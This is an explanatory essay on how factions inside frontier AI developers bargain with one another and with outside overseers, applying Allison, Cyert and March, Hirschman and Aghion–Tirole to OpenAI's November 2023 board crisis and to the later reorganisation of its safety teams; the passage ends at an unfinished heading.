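# Internal factions within AI developers and external oversight

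## The groups inside an AI company and those who oversee it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. The people who work for such a company, manage it, sit on its board and finance it want different things. News reports tend to treat the company as a single agent, which is good enough for many purposes, but sometimes the differences become public. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, and much of the staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

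A faction is a group inside a company that acts together on a shared aim, whether or not it is a formal team. External oversight is scrutiny or control by bodies outside the company, such as regulators, courts and the press. If a company behaves as a single calculating agent, an overseer only needs to make harmful conduct unprofitable. But when its conduct results from bargaining among factions, a fine or court order also strengthens some people inside the company and weakens others, which may lead to a result that nobody planned.

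### Who is inside and who is outside

Members of each group have influence largely because of what they can refuse to supply.

| Group | What its members mostly want | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Models that do no serious harm; time and computing power to study the risks | Their labour, their approval of a safety assessment, their reputation |
| Capability researchers | Stronger models, scientific standing, large computing budgets | Skills that few other people have |
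| Product and commercial executives | Releases, customers, revenue | Budgets, and knowledge of what customers will pay for |
| Founders and chief executives | Success for the company on their own terms, and continued control of it | Their leadership, and much of the information that reaches the board |
| Directors | A company that meets its legal duties and lasts | Consent to major decisions, and the chief executive's job |
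| Trustees | A company that keeps to its stated purpose | Seats on the board |
| Investors | A return on their money | Money, and in some cases computing power |

These are tendencies, and many people fit more than one row. A safety researcher who teaches a model to follow instructions reliably is also improving the product. Researchers commonly take part of their pay in stock, which gives them some of an investor's interests, and founders often sit on the board that supervises them. Legal form can also blur these categories. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Some of Anthropic's directors are elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

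The outside bodies have very different powers. A court can award damages, forbid an act or hold directors to the company's own charter, but only after somebody sues. Regulators can demand documents, impose fines and, where a statute allows it, order a product off the market. In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue companies under consumer law and also supervises charities, which matters here because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. National governments write the laws, control exports of chips and buy AI systems for their armies and agencies, so they can reward a company as well as punish it.

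Third-party evaluators are outside organisations, such as METR, that test models or review a developer's safety work. They depend on the developer for access and usually have no power to block its decisions. Their influence comes from what they publish or decline to endorse. Journalists can also only publish, but unhappy employees often reach the public through them.

### One player or several

The unitary-actor model treats a company as one decision-maker with one set of goals. The best statement of it is in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), which criticizes its counterpart in foreign policy. Allison found that most scholars explain what governments do by assuming that a nation has one set of goals, one set of perceived alternatives and a single estimate of what would follow from each. They then explain an act by finding the goal for which it would have been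 a reasonable choice. For example, they explain why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba by looking for what it stood to gain. An analyst who asks what OpenAI hoped to achieve by releasing a model in a given month makes the same assumption about the company.

Allison thought the assumption useful for many purposes because it makes a mass of activity manageable, but he objected to what it hides. He explained this with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will suppose that one player is making them in order to win. After several games, the observer might begin to suspect that several players with separate aims share power over the pieces and bargain over each move. For example, a black rook's move might help lose a black knight and bring Black no comparable gain, but leave that rook as the main guardian of the palace on its side of the board. The move would be a blunder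 for a single player, but it gives whoever controls the rook a more important role.

Allison called this third way of explaining events bureaucratic politics. In his second, large organisations simply run their standard routines. In the third, leaders share power and disagree about what to do, and the disagreement matters enough to fight over. Sometimes one group wins outright. More often the groups pull in different directions and produce an outcome none of them intended. Allison was writing about governments, and companies are more hierarchical. A chief executive can dismiss a head of research, a power that presidents don't have over senators. So the analogy needs some support from the study of firms.

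That support is older than Allison's paper. James March, an American organisation theorist, published "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" in 1962, and he and Richard Cyert based a book on the idea a year later. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) collects the central passages. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," Cyert and March wrote. They saw a firm as a coalition whose members share no consistent set of goals. March described the executive as a political broker who cannot end the conflict by paying everyone to agree to one overarching aim. In this coalition model, a company's decisions result from bargaining among groups with different goals.

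The groups bargain with what Cyert and March called side payments. These can be money, authority or personal treatment, but many are commitments about policy. A promise about policy gains support and also settles what the firm will try to do. Gibbons gives the example of a business-school dean who wins a working majority of the faculty by promising to build the school around strategy and organisations instead of finance and accounting. The head of an AI company who needs the safety researchers' support might likewise promise them a share of the computing power, or a review before every release.

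Gibbons also explains that promises of this kind are fragile because contracts often cannot specify the decisions made inside a firm. The dean's colleagues cannot sue if the new posts go to accountants, and the safety researchers are in much the same position. Leaders keep these promises because they still need the support of their colleagues or researchers.

The models differ most clearly in how they explain why a company changes course. If a company is one actor, it does so when the interest of the whole company changes, for example because a rival has appeared or a new law has passed. In a coalition, a shift in the relative strength of its groups is enough, so a few departures or one new director can reverse a policy even if the market hasn't changed. In practice the market for AI is always changing, which makes this difference harder to observe.

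### Leaving, objecting and really deciding

A member of an organisation who dislikes its course can leave, or stay and object. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, called these responses exit and voice; loyalty is what inclines a person to choose voice. He argued that exit can undermine voice. When a state school is failing, for example, the parents who care most about teaching are the first to move their children elsewhere. The school barely feels the loss, but it no longer has the parents who would have complained most effectively. A frontier developer that can easily absorb the resignation of its most worried safety researchers is in the same position, and each resignation weakens later objections within the company.

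Exit and voice can be combined, however. Hirschman remarked that the hippies of his day withdrew from society so conspicuously that their exit was closer to voice than that of the pioneers who had simply gone west. A researcher who resigns with a public letter is likewise using both.

The other distinction needed here is between formal authority, the legal right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what is decided. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built a small mathematical model of how they separate. A superior and a subordinate look for a project. The superior could be a board, the subordinate the management. The superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e, and for each of them learning takes effort. When the superior has formal authority, her expected payoff is

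u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here B is her gain from the project she would like best, α (between 0 and 1) is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the loss to her from the effort of informing herself. If she is informed, she picks her own project. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his, because it is probably worth something to her and a blind choice might be disastrous. So he gets his way with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose, for illustration, that a board is informed one time in five (E = 0.2) and management nine times in ten (e = 0.9). The board has formal authority in every case, but it chooses for itself in only 20 percent of them. It approves management's choice in 72 percent, and in the remaining 8 percent neither knows enough to act.

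Aghion and Tirole then consider what makes E small. A superior with too many matters to supervise will learn little about each. When a decision is urgent, she has less time to investigate and is more likely to approve it after a cursory look. When several owners split the gains, each may leave the checking to the others. All three conditions fit a part-time board facing a launch date fairly well.

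In the model, the subordinate benefits from helping his superior become better informed only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of his own best outcome that he can expect when she gets hers. An executive who knows the business well and whose aims are far from the board's therefore gains by keeping quiet. The model leaves out honesty and legal duties of disclosure, both of which encourage speaking up. The same logic applies one level down, where managers depend on the researchers who have tested the AI model.

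Allison described a real case of this three decades before the theory appeared. In October 1962 President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a "surgical" air strike on the missiles in Cuba. The Air Force told him it could not guarantee success. Its planners had not carefully studied a limited strike. They had classed the missiles as mobile and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. Kennedy turned to a blockade. In the second week civilian experts found that the "mobile" missiles took six days to move and reassemble, and the limited strike became an option again. Kennedy's right to decide was never disputed, but he had lacked a source of information independent of the people who would carry out the order. A third-party evaluator could be such a source for a board.

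### Why profit might settle the matter anyway

The internal politics of AI companies could be real and still make no difference to what the companies do. The argument for this view starts from the cost of computing power. Only the large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, the biggest investors can pay for training at the frontier, and they expect a return. If one of them came to believe that a developer might shelve a finished model for ethical reasons, beyond what legal liability required, it would do better to back a rival or build its own model. A developer whose leaders accept large financial losses for the sake of safety will therefore lose its funding and soon fall behind the frontier. Competition leaves only the developers that seek profit, whatever their founders intended, even if nobody involved is greedy or insincere.

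If that is right, then unusual boards, trusts and charters survive only because they have not yet obstructed major investors. Once they do, investors can move the computing power elsewhere, and the research teams will follow. Voluntary safety policies last only as long as the leadership wants them to. A company's policy staff are lobbyists, however sincerely they worry about risk, because no profit-seeking company will keep paying people to design rules that hurt it. Employees who cannot accept the company's course leave or are dismissed, and the company replaces them.

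The argument can also explain why these companies fund so much genuine safety research. Much of that research makes products more reliable, and most of it is cheap compared with training. Delay hurts a company in a race far more, so a safety team that asks for five percent of the computing power is asking for less, commercially, than one that asks for a month's delay. Safety researchers should therefore tend to get the budgets they want but not the release dates. A defender of the coalition model can accept all of this and reply that it describes a bargain in which each side gives up what it values least.

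This argument has two weaknesses. First, competition rules out only those choices that cost more than a company can afford, and a developer with a comfortable lead or patient investors can afford a lot. When two options are about equally profitable, somebody inside the company must choose between them. Second, the argument is hard to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any safety measure that survives as cheap or good for publicity and cite any that fails as proof. A counterexample would have to be a developer that stuck to a very expensive safety decision and stayed at the frontier.

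Much of the argument depends on researchers going where the computing power is, and fails if the computing power has to go where they are.

### How much power the staff have

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argues that AI researchers had the leverage over their employers. Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Most of the conditions favoured the researchers. Their employers' products needed constant upkeep and depended on public goodwill. Replacements were hard to find, and a company could not keep running with only a few staff. Specialists with little or no industry experience were earning between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock, a fair sign that demand exceeded supply. Researchers also shared a culture, formed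 at the same few conferences, and seemed willing to act on it. In a small survey of British technology workers, 16 percent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general.

However, few of these workers belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements limited what they could say in public, even after they left.

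The record up to 2019 supports this to some extent. In 2018 fifty researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous-weapons project with an arms company, and the university soon clarified that it would not do such work. Later that year 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped end forced arbitration for the company's full-time workers. After an earlier staff protest, Google had already decided not to renew its Project Maven contract with the American military.

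Belfield describes employees as a veto player on military work, meaning that the status quo cannot change without their agreement. Managers and officials seem to have thought the decision was between the two of them, then discovered that employees were a third party to it. A veto protects the status quo, so it helps researchers who refuse to start building weapons. But at a company that releases a new model every few months, releasing models is the status quo, and those who want to stop a release have to get others to agree with them.

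Belfield also expected some of these advantages to erode. Estimates of the talent pool already ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000 people, and universities were training more. Newcomers from outside the small conference world might not share its norms. If companies moved from research towards implementation, their staff would not need to be as exceptional. AI systems that do the research themselves, which Belfield did not consider, would weaken the researchers' position in the same way.

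Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, goes further and suggests that power in AI companies rests more with the people who build the technology than with their chief executives. The reasoning is again supply and demand. Perhaps a hundred people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, the author had once heard from an AI technologist, and the best researchers earned $5 million a year or more. Those who leave can also found competitors, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI. (Whether a new competitor restrains the old company or merely adds another runner to the race is open to argument.)

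The author is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. That explains the good access but is also a reason for care, since investors in AI companies stand to gain if people believe that employees can protect the public faster than legislators can. Some of the evidence can't be checked, such as the essay's report that executives agree in private conversations about the power of their staff. The essay concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace those who resign.

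Another difficulty for both accounts is that the staff who hold power may not be the people worried about safety. The Brookings author thinks employees have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of the company's stock, which is hard to reconcile with pay on that scale if much of it comes as stock. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used the threat of mass resignation to overturn a decision by the board of a nonprofit.

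### A release decision in numbers

An invented example makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a company releases a model early if

V > H + pL

where V is the value of early release, H the expected penalty from outside (fines, lawsuits, lost customers), L the loss if key staff leave, and p the chance that they do. Let V = 100, H = 30 and L = 200. The release goes ahead as long as 100 is greater than 30 + 200p, so the staff stop it only if p exceeds 0.35.

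Outside penalties and internal dissent add together, so if regulators raise H from 30 to 50, the threshold falls to 0.25 and a less united staff can stop the release. If H stays at 30 but replacements become plentiful and L drops to 60, then H + pL can never exceed 90, and the company releases even if every key employee is certain to leave. A large enough V has the same effect. People who think profit decides everything are in effect claiming that V is very large and L is modest, whereas L was large for Belfield's researchers.

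The chance p is the leadership's belief about what staff will do, so a signed pledge to resign can raise it before anyone leaves, if the leadership believes the signatories. Hirschman's problem also applies here. Suppose p is 0.4, which is enough to hold back the release, and then the most determined objectors resign over a different dispute. Among the remaining staff p might be 0.2, and the next release goes ahead.

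So far a single decision-maker has done the calculation, and the staff have counted only as a cost. That is the unitary-actor model with one extra term. In a coalition, the members may not agree on the figures. Suppose p is 0.1, and the commercial executives put H at 30 while the safety testers, who know of a flaw, put it at 90. With early release worth 100, the executives would go ahead because they calculate costs of 50, and the testers would wait because they calculate costs of 110. On the coalition model, the outcome depends on which estimate reaches the people with formal authority and whether they can check it. On the unitary model, the disagreement hardly matters, because a company that kept getting such calculations wrong would not stay at the frontier for long.

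## OpenAI's board removes its chief executive, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Donations did not cover the cost of computing power, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could put money into it for a share of its profits up to a cap, and employees received profit interests as part of their pay, but neither group got a vote. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, could replace its chief executive at any time, and owed its legal duty to the mission.

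Microsoft, by far the largest investor, put $13 billion into the for-profit arm over five years, according to Courthouse News. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, but it had no seat on the board. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this arrangement because it could resist pressure from investors. She added that it depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

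McCauley gave that testimony in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had put $38 million into it in its first years. Musk accused Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his deputy Greg Brockman of abandoning the charitable mission to enrich insiders. The trial, held in Oakland in spring 2026, produced much of the best evidence about November 2023. That evidence is limited because the witnesses were recalling events from two and a half years earlier, some still had money in OpenAI, and each side's lawyers chose questions that helped their case.

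### How four directors came to agree

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, and three left during the year. The remaining six were Altman; Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; and three directors from outside the company. The outside directors were McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy at Georgetown University. Removing Altman required four of the six votes, so the three outsiders could not do it without Sutskever. On the nine-member board, it would have required five votes, one more than the four of them had.

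Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it, because it wasn't feasible (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." At the outside directors' request, he assembled a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

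Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, with whom Sutskever had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Murati was also his source for a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. She had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

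In the memo, Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the Deployment Safety Board's review of GPT-4 Turbo, a model from that autumn. This joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed models before release. When he testified in 2025, Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had learned nothing that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

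Murati had her own complaints as early as September 2022. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from that month, apparently shared with Altman, in which she objected to constant panic and shifting priorities and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. In recorded testimony, she said that he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

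Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. This didn't surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, also report her account that the dismissal started when Sutskever approached her to express serious concerns about Altman.

Toner and Sutskever were unlikely allies. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman. The group that removed Altman was a coalition in Cyert and March's sense, formed for one decision, and it had no agreed plan for what came after.

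### Five days

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced it on Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman but let him stay on as president. He resigned the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) repeats Brockman's account that Murati was the only member of the management team who had known in advance.

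By Saturday investors and employees were pressing the board to take Altman back, and news outlets reported that it was willing. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". In a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembers it, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Legally, she had a point, since the directors' duty was to the mission and not to the company's survival, but her reply was a very poor way to persuade staff to stay. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were such circumstances.

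That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday the board issued a statement standing by its decision, which Murati refused to sign. Between that evening and Monday morning, she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about whether he could return. At about half past two he asked for a hint of how things were going, and she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him the directors did not care if everyone quit. According to the messages, Murati had also rehired him during her two days as interim chief executive. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former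 head of the video-streaming site Twitch.

On Monday 20 November Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab inside Microsoft. The same day OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to resign and join them there unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned itself. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for all of them. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures out of 700 employees that day, and Field gives more than 750 within days, so the workforce must have been larger than 700. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed Altman's dismissal. He later testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

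The two sides reached an agreement in principle late on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Altman and Brockman had their jobs back. Neither regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, became the board's chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, became a director. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had demanded that every director leave.

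### Why the decision did not hold

The board was probably within its rights. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly discharge a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but his view of what such boards are for is an ordinary one. When a board has formal but not real authority, it usually approves whatever management proposes. OpenAI's directors instead formed their own view of Altman and decided to remove him, but could not carry the decision out.

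OpenAI's staff were free to leave because California does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor, and Microsoft promised to match their pay. The fear of being the only one to leave usually stops mass resignations, but Microsoft's offer let the whole team move together and keep the same boss.

OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft held a licence to much of its technology, so a Microsoft lab staffed by OpenAI's researchers could have continued most of the work. The directors would have kept a company with few staff that could not serve its customers for long. They might have looked for new investors, but few would have funded an AI company whose researchers had left.

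Microsoft's position was also uncomfortable. GeekWire reports that Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He needed the research team to stay intact, and it mattered less which company employed it. Murati had a similar concern. On the Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

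Microsoft, the investor that supplied OpenAI's computers, got the chief executive it wanted, but the order of events suggests that its commercial power alone did not settle the dispute. Nadella sided with Altman throughout the weekend, yet the directors held out and appointed Shear. They gave way only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. It is hard to say how much of that was the staff's own power, because their threat would have been far less credible without Microsoft's offer to hire them.

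The directors had badly misjudged the staff. In terms of the earlier release decision example, they acted as if p, the chance that key people would leave, was close to zero. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way." He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

Employees also heard no explanation of the decision from the board's two best witnesses, Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence, and Sutskever, who had compiled it. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "she didn't realize that ...". Toner has an interest in this version because it moves some of the blame away from the board. But Toner also testified that Murati had told the directors she did not want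 to serve as interim chief executive unless they could legitimise the decision, and they had hardly done so, since they gave the public no examples.

### Safety, candour, rivalry or money

The sworn evidence only partly supports the view, held by many outsiders, that the dismissal was a dispute about safety. Fan and Nguyen cite a source who blamed a clash of cultures, with Altman and Brockman favouring commercialisation and Sutskever and his allies favouring the nonprofit mission. But Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". Shear, who took over after the dismissal and had no part in the decision, wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The most specific safety allegation at the trial concerned GPT-4 Turbo, and it was mainly about dishonesty. Schizer was asked to assume that Altman had released the model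 without a safety review and falsely told colleagues that it needed none. He answered that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

The directors' concerns about Altman's candour explain his removal better. They gave this reason on the first day, and those who testified still gave it in 2026. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. McCauley had serious doubts about whether the board could trust what he told it, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise sharply. These directors saw a chief executive they could not trust as a safety problem in himself. Murati seems to have understood them this way, since she texted Altman that they did not want his "hand on agi".

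Under cross-examination, Altman was told that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had each testified that he lied to or misled them, and he disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reports. The four witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of what Sutskever gave the directors came from Murati, and he did not check it. However, Toner's complaint about ChatGPT and Murati's about what Altman told her were both first-hand.

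Personal rivalry may well explain why Sutskever and Murati went to the board. Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The affair can be read as Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Murati defending their positions. Rivalry doesn't explain why three directors who had no jobs at OpenAI believed them, although Toner, whose own seat had been under discussion, may have had reason to act quickly.

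Financial interest explains the employees' revolt better than it explains the board's vote. In November 2023 OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell some of their holdings to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The outside directors held no equity, and none of the evidence described here links the sale to their decision. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, which gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back. But carrying out their threat would have made their holdings nearly worthless, so those who signed for the money were betting that the board would yield or that Microsoft would make up the loss.

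Nobody polled the signatories on their motives. They wrote that the board had undermined OpenAI's mission, and they may have believed this while also thinking about the value of their holdings. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity that weekend, although he had as much reason to be as anyone. By 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

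### The WilmerHale review and the new board

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the earlier board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever's later testimony about the unchecked memo supported that criticism.

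OpenAI did not publish the full findings. In a May 2024 essay for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had offered few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not let employees, the press or the public see the investigators' report. They were interested parties, but the objection is a good one. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether WilmerHale found the allegations of lying true, false or unproven, because "did not require removal" is compatible with all three.

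Another difficulty was that the investigators worked for Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the agreement that had brought Altman back. When the two men announced the result, they also returned him to the board. This doesn't show that they steered the inquiry. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he was too far removed by then to judge the investigation itself.

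Three more directors joined the board with Altman in March 2024: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the directors who arrived after the crisis worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

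In November 2023, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed possible OpenAI directors with Altman in a text thread, which the court later released with the names visible. Neither Microsoft nor Altman had a vote on the appointments, but they were discussing who should supervise him. When Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud, was suggested, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied "strong, strong no", which GeekWire used as the title of its article. Greene did not join the board, though the thread doesn't prove that Scott's opinion was the reason.

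### How the lawsuit ended

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a jury of nine found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports her saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot.

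The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or whether Microsoft had helped, because the verdict form instructed them to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late. A Chinese-language legal analysis, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), reports that by late summer the court had not granted Musk's request for a separate final judgment, which would have let him appeal at once. His competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open, as did OpenAI's counterclaims against him. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge had expressed doubts about the competition claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, and that on 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a federal judge from Alabama, to mediate.

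The public learned far more about the events of November 2023 from Musk's lawsuit, which failed because he filed it too late, than from OpenAI's own review. Musk, who had a competing AI company, had no duty to inform anyone. But the rules of litigation forced executives to testify under oath and hand over their messages, which neither employees nor journalists could have made them do.

### What an outside authority could have done

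No public authority intervened openly during the five days. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and California, where it operated, were best placed to do so because both supervise charities. Either could have demanded documents, warned the parties against giving away charitable assets or asked a court for an emergency order. If someone had sued, a court could also have ruled quickly on whether the four directors had validly dismissed Altman, but their authority to do so was hardly in doubt.

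The directors needed researchers and computers, which no official could supply. A court will not order employees to keep working for an employer they want to leave, and Microsoft was entitled to offer OpenAI's staff jobs. Competition regulators might have treated the transfer of an entire workforce as a merger. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did so in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI company, but it needed months to decide and then cleared the deal. Less than three weeks before the crisis, President Biden had signed an executive order that would require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, but it gave no agency a say in who ran the companies.

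An attorney general could have done more ten months earlier, in January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion and increased its claim on OpenAI's future revenue. Schizer, working from facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume, testified that the nonprofit gave up significant value in that deal without properly assessing what it received in return. An attorney general could have asked the directors then whether they had properly assessed the deal, and how they would replace a chief executive if their main investor objected. The staff had not yet taken sides, and OpenAI still had some ability to negotiate where it got its computing power.

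## Safety teams at OpenAI and xAI

The directors who dismissed Altman had the legal right to do so, but they had neither the staff nor the computers. OpenAI's safety researchers, by contrast, knew the models well and worked beside the people who built them, but the leadership decided how much computing power they got and whom they reported to. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI closed or reorganized most of their teams.

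### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human goals and values. OpenAI promised that, over the next four years, it would give the team 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured.

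OpenAI's commitment of a fifth of its mid-2023 computing capacity over four years can be read in different ways, but on any reading the team's share of the total shrinks as the company grows. Suppose, for illustration, that capacity tripled every year. If the team could use the full fifth throughout, it would have 20 percent of the total in the first year, about 7 percent in the second and less than 1 percent in the fourth. If OpenAI meant to spread the fifth over the four years, the team would start at 5 percent and finish at about 0.2 percent.

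Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Its sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that month that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. He was explaining his resignation, which came in the same week as Sutskever's. He had been at odds with OpenAI's leadership before he left, according to Fortune (2025). *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) took its headline from his complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI dissolved the team and gave its work to others.

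OpenAI apparently withheld its safety team's computing budget, which is slightly awkward for the view that profit decides everything. That view predicts that safety teams will get their budgets but not the delays they ask for. Perhaps the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power was always hard to give up, since every other team wanted the same chips. Another possible explanation is internal politics. Altman needed Sutskever's support when OpenAI made the promise, but needed it much less after the board crisis.

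More researchers left OpenAI after Leike. By August, about 16 people there worked on AGI safety, down from about 30, according to an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo reported in Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo had left in April and refused to sign the company's restrictive exit agreement. He made the estimate from outside the company, but the article names eight people who had left, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo thought they had given up individually rather than as a coordinated group. Departures spread over several months put far less pressure on Altman than the staff's joint threat had put on the board.

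In October 2024, Miles Brundage resigned, and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he had led. Its economic researchers went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage did not specify where the team's other members would go, and that he was among the people at OpenAI who had run into trouble over research they wanted to publish.

### Safety moves under research

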